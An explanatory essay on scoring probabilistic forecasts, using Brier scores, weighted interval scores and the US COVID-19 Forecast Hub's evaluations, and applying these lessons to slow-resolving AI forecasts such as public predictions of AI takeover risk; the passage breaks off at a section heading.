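# Judging AI Forecasters When Outcomes Are Slow: Lessons from the Scoring of COVID-19 Forecasts

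## What it takes to hold a forecaster to account

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a bank fails this year. One outcome rarely settles whether such a forecast was good. Rain on a day with a 30% forecast does not make the forecaster wrong, since it should rain on about three such days in ten. Judging forecasters therefore takes many forecasts and a record of how they turned out. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to do this when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score that now bears his name.

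During the COVID-19 pandemic, this record-keeping was public and fast. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a research lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the Forecast Hub, an archive of forecasts of cases, hospitalisations and deaths. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the archive held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Teams forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead, so they could see within a month how far off they had been. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) later scored the forecasts at these horizons in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*.

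Forecasts about AI seldom get that treatment. The events that matter most, such as the arrival of machines that outperform people at nearly every task, may be years away, and some questions about them have no observable answer.

A forecaster of AI is a person, panel or AI system that forecasts the progress or effects of AI. An AI system that forecasts is a language model, or a program built on one, that gives probabilities for future events of any kind, such as elections or floods. A language model that gives probabilities for the date of superintelligence is both. It matters whether the forecaster is a person or a model, because a person's reputation carries over from one forecast to the next, while a developer can replace a model long before its long-range forecasts can be checked. But a model can build up a record faster than any panel, because it can answer a thousand short-range questions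 in an afternoon.

### From a forecast to a consequence

Here, a forecaster is accountable if its recorded accuracy affects its reputation, reward or influence. This requires a written record, a rule for settling the question, an outcome, a score, something to compare the score with, and someone who acts on the result. If any of these is missing, the others are of little use.

The record has to include the probability and the exact wording, and memory is a poor substitute. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Lance Fortnow, graded his own forecasts about the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem in theoretical computer science, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011 and was wrong, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026 and was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046, which he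 marks "right literally but wrong really" because he had 10 to 20 years in mind and the proof took seven months. A stranger grading only the wording would have given him two out of three and missed the largest surprise, since "by 2046" counts any earlier date as a success. If he had written down a probability for each five-year period, the record would have shown the miss without his having to admit it.

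A forecast question is resolved when an observed outcome settles it under rules that everyone involved accepted beforehand. These rules are hard to write for AI. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five different definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even technical quantities can be hard to define. To forecast how many computing operations a dollar will buy, someone must decide whether to count 64-bit or 8-bit operations, and how to count the dollars when a chip maker invests in a start-up that spends the money on the investor's own chips. Without such rules, two forecasters can both claim afterwards that they were right, but writing the rules takes considerable effort for each question.

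Forecasters may face no consequences, or the consequences may encourage the wrong behaviour. Sempere notes that forecasting platforms mostly pay badly or not at all, so forecasting stays a hobby and people drop out as their careers advance. He adds that the scoring on Metaculus, a large public platform, favoured users who forecast on many questions, which left them little time to study each one.

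### Scoring a probability

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

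Squaring looks like an arbitrary choice, and the reason for it is honesty. Brier's worry was that forecasters would end up "playing the system", stating whatever scored well instead of what they thought. Suppose a forecaster truly believes that an event has a 70% chance. Before the outcome is known, the score she expects from reporting some probability *q* is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*².

The table sets this against a rule that uses the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring.

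| Probability she reports | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (her belief) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening gets her best expected Brier score by reporting 70%. If she were scored on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would do best by claiming a certainty she does not have. Reporting her true belief *p* is always best under the Brier score, because the expected score for a report *q* is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². She cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports what she believes.

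A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. It traces the idea back to at least 1952 and the name to 1968. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the idea developed during the 1970s into a principled way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology. Other kinds of forecast have proper rules too, such as the weighted interval score, which evaluators used for COVID-19 forecasts given as ranges.

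A score means little until it is compared with that of a baseline, a simple rule that the forecaster has to beat to show skill. Brier illustrated his score with ten real forecasts of rain, for a period in which it rained three times. The forecaster averaged 0.095 on the scale above; Brier's own figure is double that because he added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". Someone who couldn't tell one day from another and put 30% on rain every time would have averaged 0.21. Meteorologists often express the gain over the baseline as a skill score, which is 0 for the baseline and 1 for perfection. Brier's forecaster gets (0.21 − 0.095) / 0.21, or about 0.55.

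A forecaster can instead be compared with rivals, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, a forecaster could outscore a better one by picking easier questions.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance occur. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They were overconfident, and could have improved just by adjusting their scale. But good calibration is not enough. Where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

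Rare events make all of this harder. Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of striking in any year. Until the catastrophe comes, a forecaster who says 2% each year will have a worse record than one who says 0%. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster does worse by 0.0004 in each quiet year and better by 0.0396 in the year of the catastrophe, enough to offset 99 quiet years. But the chance that a whole decade passes quietly is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, and in that case a ten-year track record ranks the wrong forecaster first, even under a proper scoring rule.

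### Outcomes that come late, or never

A team that forecast COVID-19 deaths every week for a year could be scored on some fifty rounds of outcomes, each covering many places. By contrast, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who forecast AI, disagree about whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil puts the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. Both have given a probability for the same dated event, but its outcome will be only weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as exactly 50%, an observer who starts out trusting both equally should move to about 71% in Kokotajlo's favour if the explosion comes, and to about 62% in Erdil's if it does not. Erdil's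 median date for full automation is 2040, so a test of that forecast is some fourteen years away.

Slow outcomes also keep forecasters from practising. Sempere suspects that people who train on short questions learn that things change more slowly than one expects, which may mislead them when they forecast decades ahead.

Some forecasts cannot be checked, even after a long wait. Suppose a panel warns of a high risk of disaster from AI, a government responds with strict rules, and no disaster follows. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules, so nobody can tell whether the panel was right. Asking for the probability of disaster if the government does nothing makes the question clearer, but that question can never be resolved once the government acts.

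Some outcomes would be clear, but nobody could collect the score afterwards, as with human extinction. Sempere points out that great good fortune causes a similar problem, because a prize for correctly predicting unimaginable wealth is worth very little to people who have it. With extinction, any record that people can read will favour the forecaster who gave the lower probability, whatever the true risk was. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 50% chance and another gives it 1%. If it does not happen, they score 0.25 and 0.0001. If it does, they would score 0.25 and 0.98, but nobody would be left to record the scores.

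### Two public predictions

In November 2026 Paul Christiano warned an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. As Field (2026) quoted it in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia, the warning has a deadline but little else that a scorer could use. If no takeover comes, a forecaster who meant 20% by "high" scores 0.04 and one who meant 60% scores 0.36. The quotation also lacks a definition of a takeover, a named judge to decide whether one has happened, and a baseline or rival's figure to compare the risk with.

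Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, records more of the lecture, including a definition in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one who tried to stop the US military. He also records a probability, "something like a coin flip", for a world that develops AI as fast as possible. That forecast is conditional, so it will never resolve if governments slow development, as Christiano hopes they will. The reports also differ on its deadline. Wells attaches it to the three-year window, which runs to November 2029 because the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* dates the lectures to 9–11 November. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes the sentence without a time period but presents it as a forecast for "the next year or so".

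Christiano's one-year figures are closer to being scorable. Wilkins quotes him as giving "maybe 20 percent" to the possibility that within a year AI misalignment leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage. A week after the lectures, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers press on without precautions. The two figures are compatible because they describe different events, but a critic in November 2027 could choose whichever suited. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. Credit or blame would therefore fall on him alone, though if a takeover does happen, there may be nobody able to give him credit.

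Lance Fortnow's prediction concerns P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Fortnow believes they cannot, which mathematicians write as P ≠ NP. On 3 December 2026, he wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof is a much more clearly defined event than a takeover. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution and has published a formal statement of the problem, and "by man or machine" makes clear that a machine's proof would count. But Fortnow gives no probability, only a "strong" belief. He does not say who must accept the proof, or whether a proof that P = NP would also count against him.

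The strangest part of Fortnow's prediction is its deadline, which is his own lifetime. A proof would show immediately that he was wrong, but he can't be shown to be right until he dies. A lifetime is also an awkward unit when the pace of research is uncertain. A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, so Fortnow's confidence amounts to confidence that people would fail for centuries. Patrick thought it more reasonable to be confident only about the AI systems that exist now. That is a separate question, which could resolve much sooner.

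Fortnow has already admitted one mistaken forecast. In a 2022 article, he wrote that the field was "a long way" from an AI that could fill in the details of his proofs and verify them. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), published a month before the P versus NP post, he wrote that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years, and that he had given up predicting what it would prove next. His 2022 forecast gave no date, so nothing obliged him to admit the mistake. He still says his view of P versus NP has not wavered.

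Christiano has made a forecast that meets most of the requirements. In a 2022 post, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he gave a 4% chance that an AI built before the contest would solve the hardest problem at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. He specified how to identify the hardest problem, based on the subjects of that year's questions. His named rival was the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and he said beforehand how the result would change his mind. He would score 0.0016 if no AI solved the problem and 0.92 if one did.

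## How COVID-19 forecasts were collected and scored

Christiano's 2022 bet fixed the wording and the rival for a single question. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub did the same for thousands of questions every week. The CDC had run influenza forecasting contests since 2013, and this experience helped shape the Hub, according to *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025). Nicholas Reich, whose lab ran the Hub, explains in *How to Forecast a Pandemic* (2021) that it opened in April 2020 because policy makers needed more than one model.

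### A week at the Forecast Hub

According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, any team could take part regardless of experience, and the organisers did not reject forecasts just because their numbers looked odd. For the first month, the organisers copied forecasts from teams' own websites and converted them to a common format. From May 2020, each team had to upload its own file to a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, usually on a Sunday or Monday. A team with several models had to name one as its primary model, and evaluators scored only that one. This prevented teams from entering many variants and later pointing to the best.

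A full forecast of deaths consisted of 23 numbers called quantiles. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. If a team's 90% quantile for Ohio is 400, the team gives a 90% chance of 400 deaths or fewer there. The 23 quantiles are the median and the two ends of eleven ranges, the narrowest of which should contain the outcome 10% of the time and the widest 98%. The Hub asked for only seven quantiles for cases, to keep the files manageable, because teams could also forecast cases for more than 3,000 counties.

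Every team forecast deaths over the same dates. For any forecast submitted between Tuesday 6 October and Monday 12 October 2020, "one week ahead" meant the deaths reported from Sunday 11 October through Saturday 17 October.

Software checked each file on arrival and rejected any that broke the format or arrived more than two days after its stated date, so nobody could wait for the outcome before forecasting it. The repository recorded when each file arrived and kept old versions. A team that found a bug could replace its file if it affirmed that the new forecast used only data available at the original deadline. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 3,555 submissions and found that teams had sent or changed 230 of them (6%) more than a day after the deadline for this reason. The Hub had to trust the teams' statements because it did not store their models' code.

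The organisers entered two forecasts of their own, an ensemble and a baseline. The ensemble combined the teams' forecasts, and the CDC published it every week. The baseline used the latest week's count as its median forecast for the coming weeks and based its ranges on past weekly changes in the count.

Each week, software also downloaded the reported counts of cases and deaths from Johns Hopkins University, which the organisers had named as the source for scoring, and stored them with the forecasts so that anyone could score them. *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models* describes one such effort, in which researchers downloaded the archive every Sunday evening and updated the models' scores.

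### From ranges to a score

The Brier score works for yes-or-no events, but a forecast of deaths is a set of ranges. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to score these with the weighted interval score (WIS). It starts from the score for a single range:

IS = (*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × max(*l* − *y*, 0) + (2/*α*) × max(*y* − *u*, 0)

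Here *y* is the observed value, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the range, and *α* is the probability the forecaster gives to outcomes outside the range, which is 0.5 for a 50% range and 0.05 for a 95% range. The first term is the width of the range. The other two are penalties for an outcome below or above the range, and at most one of them applies. The penalty is larger when the forecaster claimed more confidence. Each death by which the outcome misses the range adds 4 points for a 50% range and 40 points for a 95% range.

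The WIS combines the scores of all the ranges with the error of the median:

WIS = [½ × |*y* − *m*| + Σ (*α*ₖ/2) × ISₖ] / (*K* + ½)

*K* is the number of ranges, *m* is the median, and |*y* − *m*| is the distance between the median and the outcome. ISₖ is the interval score of range *k*, *α*ₖ is the probability outside that range, and Σ adds the terms for all *K* ranges. The Hub used *K* = 11. With no ranges, the formula reduces to |*y* − *m*|, so evaluators can score a team that gives only a best guess on the same scale as the others.

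Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 deaths with a 50% range of 80 to 120, and 150 people die. With this single range, *K* is 1 and *α* is 0.5. The range is 40 wide and the outcome lies 30 above it, so the interval score is 40 + 4 × 30 = 160. The median is off by 50, so the WIS is (½ × 50 + ¼ × 160) / 1.5 = 43.3. The table compares this score with that of a rival team that gives the same median and a range of 60 to 150.

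| Observed deaths | 50% range | Width | Penalty | Interval score | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 80–120 | 40 | 120 | 160 | 43.3 |
| 150 | 60–150 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 31.7 |
| 100 | 80–120 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 60–150 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 15.0 |

The wider range scores 11.7 points better when 150 people die, because the outcome falls just inside it. When 100 people die, both medians are exactly right, and the wider range scores 8.3 points worse.

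The multiplier 2/*α* makes the score proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she raises the top of her 50% range by one death, she always adds 1 to its width, but she reduces the penalty by 4 if the outcome lies above the range. These effects balance when she believes the outcome has a one-in-four chance of being above the range, as it should for a 50% range. Until the 2018/2019 season, the CDC's influenza contests used a score that was easy to explain but improper, because it also gave credit for probability placed near the outcome.

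Choosing among proper scores still requires judgement. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, a vague one centred on 60 and a sharper one centred on 80, when the actual need turns out to be 190. The logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, favours the vague forecast because it gave slightly more probability to extreme outcomes. The WIS favours the sharper one because its quantiles lie closer to 190. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Correction*, later gave the WIS as 88.9 for the sharper forecast and 105.3 for the vague one, where lower is better. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the sharper forecast and 118 under the vague one, so here the WIS favours the forecast that would have served the hospital better. Bracher and colleagues accept that the logarithmic score may suit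 cases in which a single badly misguided forecast is very harmful. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, build the usefulness of a forecast for a given decision into the score.

### Relative WIS and coverage

WIS is measured in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as deaths. An error of 40 deaths is small for California but large for Vermont, and every model has larger errors in a surge than in a quiet month. Cramer and colleagues therefore report relative WIS, which in its simplest form is a model's average WIS divided by the baseline's average on the same forecasts. Suppose one model forecasts only quiet weeks and averages 20 where the baseline averages 25, while another forecasts only a winter surge and averages 60 where the baseline averages 100. The first has a relative WIS of 0.8 and the second 0.6, so the second improved more on the baseline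 even though its average WIS was three times as high.

The real calculation has to cope with dozens of models that each skipped different weeks and places. It compares each model with every other on the forecasts that both made, as in the formula that Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, give:

relative WIS of model *i* = [Π WIS(*i*)/WIS(*j*)]^(1/*N*)

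WIS(*i*) and WIS(*j*) are the average scores of models *i* and *j* on the forecasts they share, *N* is the number of models, and Π means that the ratios for every *j* are multiplied together. A score of 1 is average. Cramer and colleagues then rescaled the scores so that the baseline scores 1. After this rescaling, a model that scores 0.8 has 20% less error than the baseline, adjusted for difficulty.

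Evaluators also reported coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a given range. A model's 95% ranges should contain about 95 outcomes in 100, and a model whose ranges contain only 60 is overconfident. Coverage is easy to understand, but a forecaster could game it. Giving an extremely wide range nineteen times out of twenty and an extremely narrow one the other time would produce 95% coverage but a very poor WIS.

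### When the count itself changes

Health departments revised their figures, sometimes heavily, and some reported months of missed deaths in a single week. Eleven times, a state or territory removed so many deaths from its total that the weekly count was negative. Cramer and colleagues excluded those weeks. They scored the remaining forecasts against the data as of 16 November 2021, so revisions made after a forecast could worsen its score. They also excluded counts first published in the two weeks before that date because these might still change.

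The models' rankings barely changed when Cramer and colleagues included or excluded individual outliers and revised counts. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* similarly reports that scoring all the forecasts against two different data sources gave much the same results. The US archive preserved the counts as they stood on each date, so a later analyst can see what data a team had at the time.

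### Projections with an "if"

Unlike a forecast, which predicts what will happen, a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, contains one of the best-known projections of the pandemic. The researchers, at Imperial College London, modelled how different public health measures would change the epidemic in Britain and the United States. They calculated that even under the best mix of mitigation measures, which slow an epidemic without stopping its growth, peak demand for critical-care beds would be about eight times what hospitals could provide in an emergency.

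The UK government credits this paper by the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team with informing policy in Britain and other countries. A week after it appeared, Britain went into lockdown, a much stricter policy than mitigation. The projection that demand for beds would reach eight times the supply assumed mitigation, so it never resolved. Demand never came near that level, which would be a gross error if the figure had been an unconditional forecast. But a modeller who answers every criticism by pointing to an unmet assumption has made a claim that nobody can test.

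The Forecast Hub asked for unconditional forecasts, so a team that thought a state might close its schools had to allow for both possibilities in its ranges. Most teams did not fully comply. Cramer and colleagues report that most models depended on some explicit or implicit assumption about policy and behaviour, and that only 7 of the 28 they evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change. But all the teams had submitted their numbers as forecasts, and the evaluators scored them that way, so a team's score suffered if its assumption turned out to be wrong.

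This rule did not solve the problem of forecasts that change what they predict. Reich notes that weather forecasts don't affect the weather, but a forecast of an outbreak may affect the outbreak. His examples of responses a forecast might prompt are mosquito control against dengue in Thailand and the US troops sent to Liberia during the 2014 Ebola epidemic. Suppose a model's median forecast is 1,000 deaths a week, a governor closes restaurants in response, and 600 people die. The forecast is off by 400 whether the model was wrong or its warning worked. A reassuring forecast can fail in the opposite direction if people relax and the virus spreads. The Hub's short horizons limited this problem, since many of the people who would die in the next two or three weeks had already caught the virus. People have far more time to act on a forecast made years ahead.

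### Scoring the scenarios afterwards

In December 2020 researchers set up a second project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, to make projections three months to a year ahead. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, with four to nine teams in each. Almost every round had four scenarios, which paired each of two assumptions about one uncertainty with each of two about another. For example, a round might combine high or low vaccination with a more or less transmissible variant.

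Howerton and colleagues later scored these projections. A projection can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the model was poor, and they wanted to measure only the error due to the model. They first discarded all weeks after a variant not anticipated in the scenarios reached half of national infections, which removed 79 of 400 projected weeks. They then compared each scenario's assumptions with vaccination data and published estimates of the variants' characteristics, and kept the scenario closest to what happened, or two if the data could not show which was closer. This left 31% of all scenario-week combinations, which they scored with the same WIS and coverage measures used for the forecasts.

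The combined projection beat a "no change" baseline, with 39% less error for hospitalisations and 58% less for deaths. Its 95% ranges contained only about 79% of outcomes. It also did worse than the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble, with about 41% more error for hospitalisations and twice the error for deaths, though those forecasts could use newer data for most of the period. New variants also made the projection's assumptions outdated. On average, an unanticipated variant became dominant 22 weeks into a round, and the organisers cancelled one round before release because Omicron had already made its assumptions outdated.

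This method can show whether a group of models works when its assumptions are roughly right, and it could expose a modeller who blames every miss on the scenario. One weakness is that Howerton and colleagues chose the closest scenarios after the event. They acknowledge that this may "tip the scales" against ordinary forecasts, which had no alternative scenarios to choose from. They also expected the scenarios closest to events to score best, but these did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, a scenario with less realistic assumptions, or one that a new variant had made outdated, did at least as well, so some of the projections were right for the wrong reasons. For mask wearing, distancing and similar measures, the researchers found no data good enough to determine which scenario had come closest.

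Scenarios that never happened cannot be scored, though policy makers often need those most. One round examined the benefits of vaccinating children. The benefit is the difference between what happens in a country if it vaccinates them and what happens if it does not, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. As a better test, Howerton and colleagues suggest rerunning the models with the vaccination rates and variants that actually occurred, which is possible only if someone has kept the models in working order.

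### What made rivals comparable

The Forecast Hub's rules on format and timing ensured that any two teams forecasting Ohio's deaths answered the same question by the same deadline, but they did not require every team to forecast Ohio. Cramer and colleagues therefore scored a model only if its team had submitted complete forecasts at all four horizons, for at least 25 of 51 locations, in at least 47 of 79 weeks. They excluded national totals from their averages because such large numbers would have outweighed the states, and they excluded the territories because some had so few deaths that a model could score well by forecasting almost none.

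Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022), in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, object that the models in that evaluation had still forecast different things, and that WIS values have no intuitive meaning. They instead used only weeks and places that every model had forecast. This removes the need for any adjustment but discards a lot of data. They had 2,666 usable observations for 2021, and keeping all 27 eligible models would have left 1,313, with none from the last five weeks of the year, when many people were dying. They dropped two models and kept 1,572 observations. An evaluator whose forecasters choose their own questions must either discard evidence or rely on an adjustment such as relative WIS. Requiring everyone to answer a core set of questions from the start avoids much of this difficulty.

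Very little of this is specific to disease. After the pandemic, researchers who had run such projects turned the design into a set of free tools called the hubverse. Kerr and colleagues explain that anyone who sets up a new hub must specify in a file what to predict, how far ahead, in what form, and when each round opens. Software then checks submissions against that file. Nearly two dozen hubs use the tools, including the CDC's current COVID-19 hub, and Kerr and colleagues consider the tools general enough for other fields.

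An organiser could use the same tools to collect forecasts about AI, such as quarterly figures for benchmark scores or computing power. It would be harder to get as many outcomes to score them against, because AI has no equivalent of fifty states reporting every Saturday. Evaluators could rank each COVID-19 model on up to about 17,000 combinations of place, week and horizon, although these amount to far fewer independent tests because errors in neighbouring states and successive weeks tend to be correlated.

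## Which COVID-19 forecasting methods held up

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models' forecasts of reported COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The forecasts covered 55 places: the 50 states, Washington DC, three territories and the country as a whole. The models included the Hub's own ensemble and its "no change" baseline. The ensemble came first with a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. Of the other 26 models, 17 beat the baseline.

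The table gives the scores of seven models for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead.

| Model | Relative WIS | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 47% | 86% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| Hub baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 9% | 31% |
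| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 3.17 | 46% | 87% |

Only the ensemble came within five percentage points of the right coverage for both ranges. Most teams were overconfident, but an overconfident model could still score well. USC-SI_kJalpha had 25% less error than the baseline because its medians were good, although barely half the outcomes fell inside its 95% ranges. The last model in the table had coverage close to the baseline's, but its medians were on average almost three times as far from the outcome.

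### Rarely the best, but the most reliable

The Hub's ensemble was the only model that ranked in the top half on more than three-quarters of its forecasts, but it made the best forecast less often than any other model. Both results follow from how the Hub built it. From late July 2020, the Hub set each of the ensemble's 23 quantiles to the median of the teams' figures for that quantile. The median lies in the middle of those figures, so some team is nearly always closer to the outcome, but it is a different team each time.

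| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 150 | 115 | 22.3 |
| Model B | 110 | 101 | 160 | 23.7 |
| Model C | 140 | 112 | 102 | 18.0 |
| Median of the three | 110 | 112 | 115 | 12.3 |

The median is not the best forecast in any week, but it has the lowest average error because it avoids the misses of 40, 50 and 60 deaths.

The ensemble's lead over the best individual models was small. A health department that had chosen UMass-MechBayes in spring 2020 and kept using it would have done almost as well, but it would have had to know which model to choose. When Cramer and colleagues split the pandemic into four phases, different models led in different phases, and only the ensemble and UMass-MechBayes ranked in the top three in three of the four. The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. It did worst at times of greatest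 strain. In early December 2020, as the winter surge built, 15 of 26 other models beat its four-week-ahead forecasts.

Ensembles elsewhere did not always come first. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* found that two individual models consistently beat the ensemble. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* followed 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020 and found that the ensemble had good coverage but did not clearly beat the best single models. The evidence suggests that an ensemble will usually rank near the top, which is useful to anyone who can't tell in advance which model will do well.

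### Longer horizons and turning points

The models' forecasts of deaths had about 76% more error four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The error of the baseline, which predicts no change, grew even faster, so the models became more useful relative to it. Eleven models had a lower average error than the baseline at one week, and 19 did at four weeks.

Few teams tried to forecast much further ahead. Cramer and colleagues say in their abstract that the error at 20 weeks was three to five times the error at one week, but their detailed results give 2.9 to 4 times, based on the only two teams that forecast that far ahead for all 50 states. The largest part of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, because the models did not allow enough for a new wave. The timing of peaks was also hard to forecast. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* compares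 seven models that covered many countries, and finds that they missed the date of peak deaths by 29 days on average when forecasting eight weeks ahead.

Forecasts were at their worst when the trend changed. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges. Cramer and colleagues warn against scoring forecasters only on such periods, even though forecasts matter most then. Someone who predicted a dramatic change every week would score well if only the weeks with a dramatic change were counted, because the evaluation would leave out the false alarms.

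### The withdrawal of case forecasts

Deaths were easier to forecast than cases because modellers can estimate deaths from cases already reported, while cases have no equally reliable early indicator. But case forecasts are more useful because they leave more time to act.

The CDC began publishing the Hub's ensemble forecasts of cases in August 2020. By September 2021 the Hub's directors had decided that most of them were not fit to publish, and Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues explained why in a blog post. One week ahead, the ensemble's 95% ranges had contained between 89% and 92% of outcomes for cases, hospitalisations and deaths. Four weeks ahead, they had contained 88% of outcomes for deaths but less than 80% for cases. Coverage was much worse than these averages in some periods, when fewer than half the states' case counts fell inside the 95% ranges for several weeks in a row.

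The directors gave more weight to the run of bad weeks than to any single one. All the states tend to rise and fall together, so a single bad week could reflect one piece of bad luck repeated across fifty states. Several consecutive bad weeks, in more than one wave, meant that the ranges were systematically too narrow. The directors adopted an informal rule that a published forecast should never go more than three consecutive weeks with its 95% ranges containing under half the outcomes. They also checked relative WIS, since coverage alone can be gamed. On 6 September they cut the ensemble's case forecasts from four weeks to two. On 27 September they cut them to one week and limited hospitalisation forecasts to 14 days. Forecasts of deaths passed these checks and stayed at four weeks.

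The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In a CDC-led study, *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only seven of 22 case models beat the baseline at the state level, compared with 18 of 27 death models (both counts include the ensemble). The 95% ranges contained the reported cases less than half the time in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The last set of forecasts the CDC posted, as Omicron spread, was the worst. In most places, the reported cases fell outside the 95% range at every horizon, including one week.

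This is the clearest example from the pandemic of scores changing practice. An organisation examined its own published record, found that some of its forecasts were unreliable, and stopped issuing them. It kept collecting and archiving the longer-range forecasts so that any improvement would be visible, and said it would reconsider if they were good through both the rise and the fall of another wave.

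The Hub's decision to stop publishing case forecasts was also slow and somewhat improvised. According to Lopez and colleagues, real-time evaluation had found coverage below 50% in November 2020, even for forecasts one week ahead. The Hub published case forecasts for ten more months after this first clear warning. Reich and colleagues acknowledge that they had no criteria fixed in advance and chose their rule after looking at the results. If they had written the rule down in August 2020, the first winter wave might have triggered it. The Hub dropped a type of forecast but kept every team in the ensemble and continued to weight them equally.

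The directors looked for a better model to publish instead. The best candidate for cases was LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models whose makers adjusted the weights by hand each week. It beat the Hub's ensemble on most measures and was the only entry whose 95% ranges contained at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the nation. But its team stopped submitting in June 2021, just before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether it would have done better than the models that failed then. Karlen-pypm predicted some upswings in cases well but often overshot badly near the peak.

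### Mechanistic and statistical models

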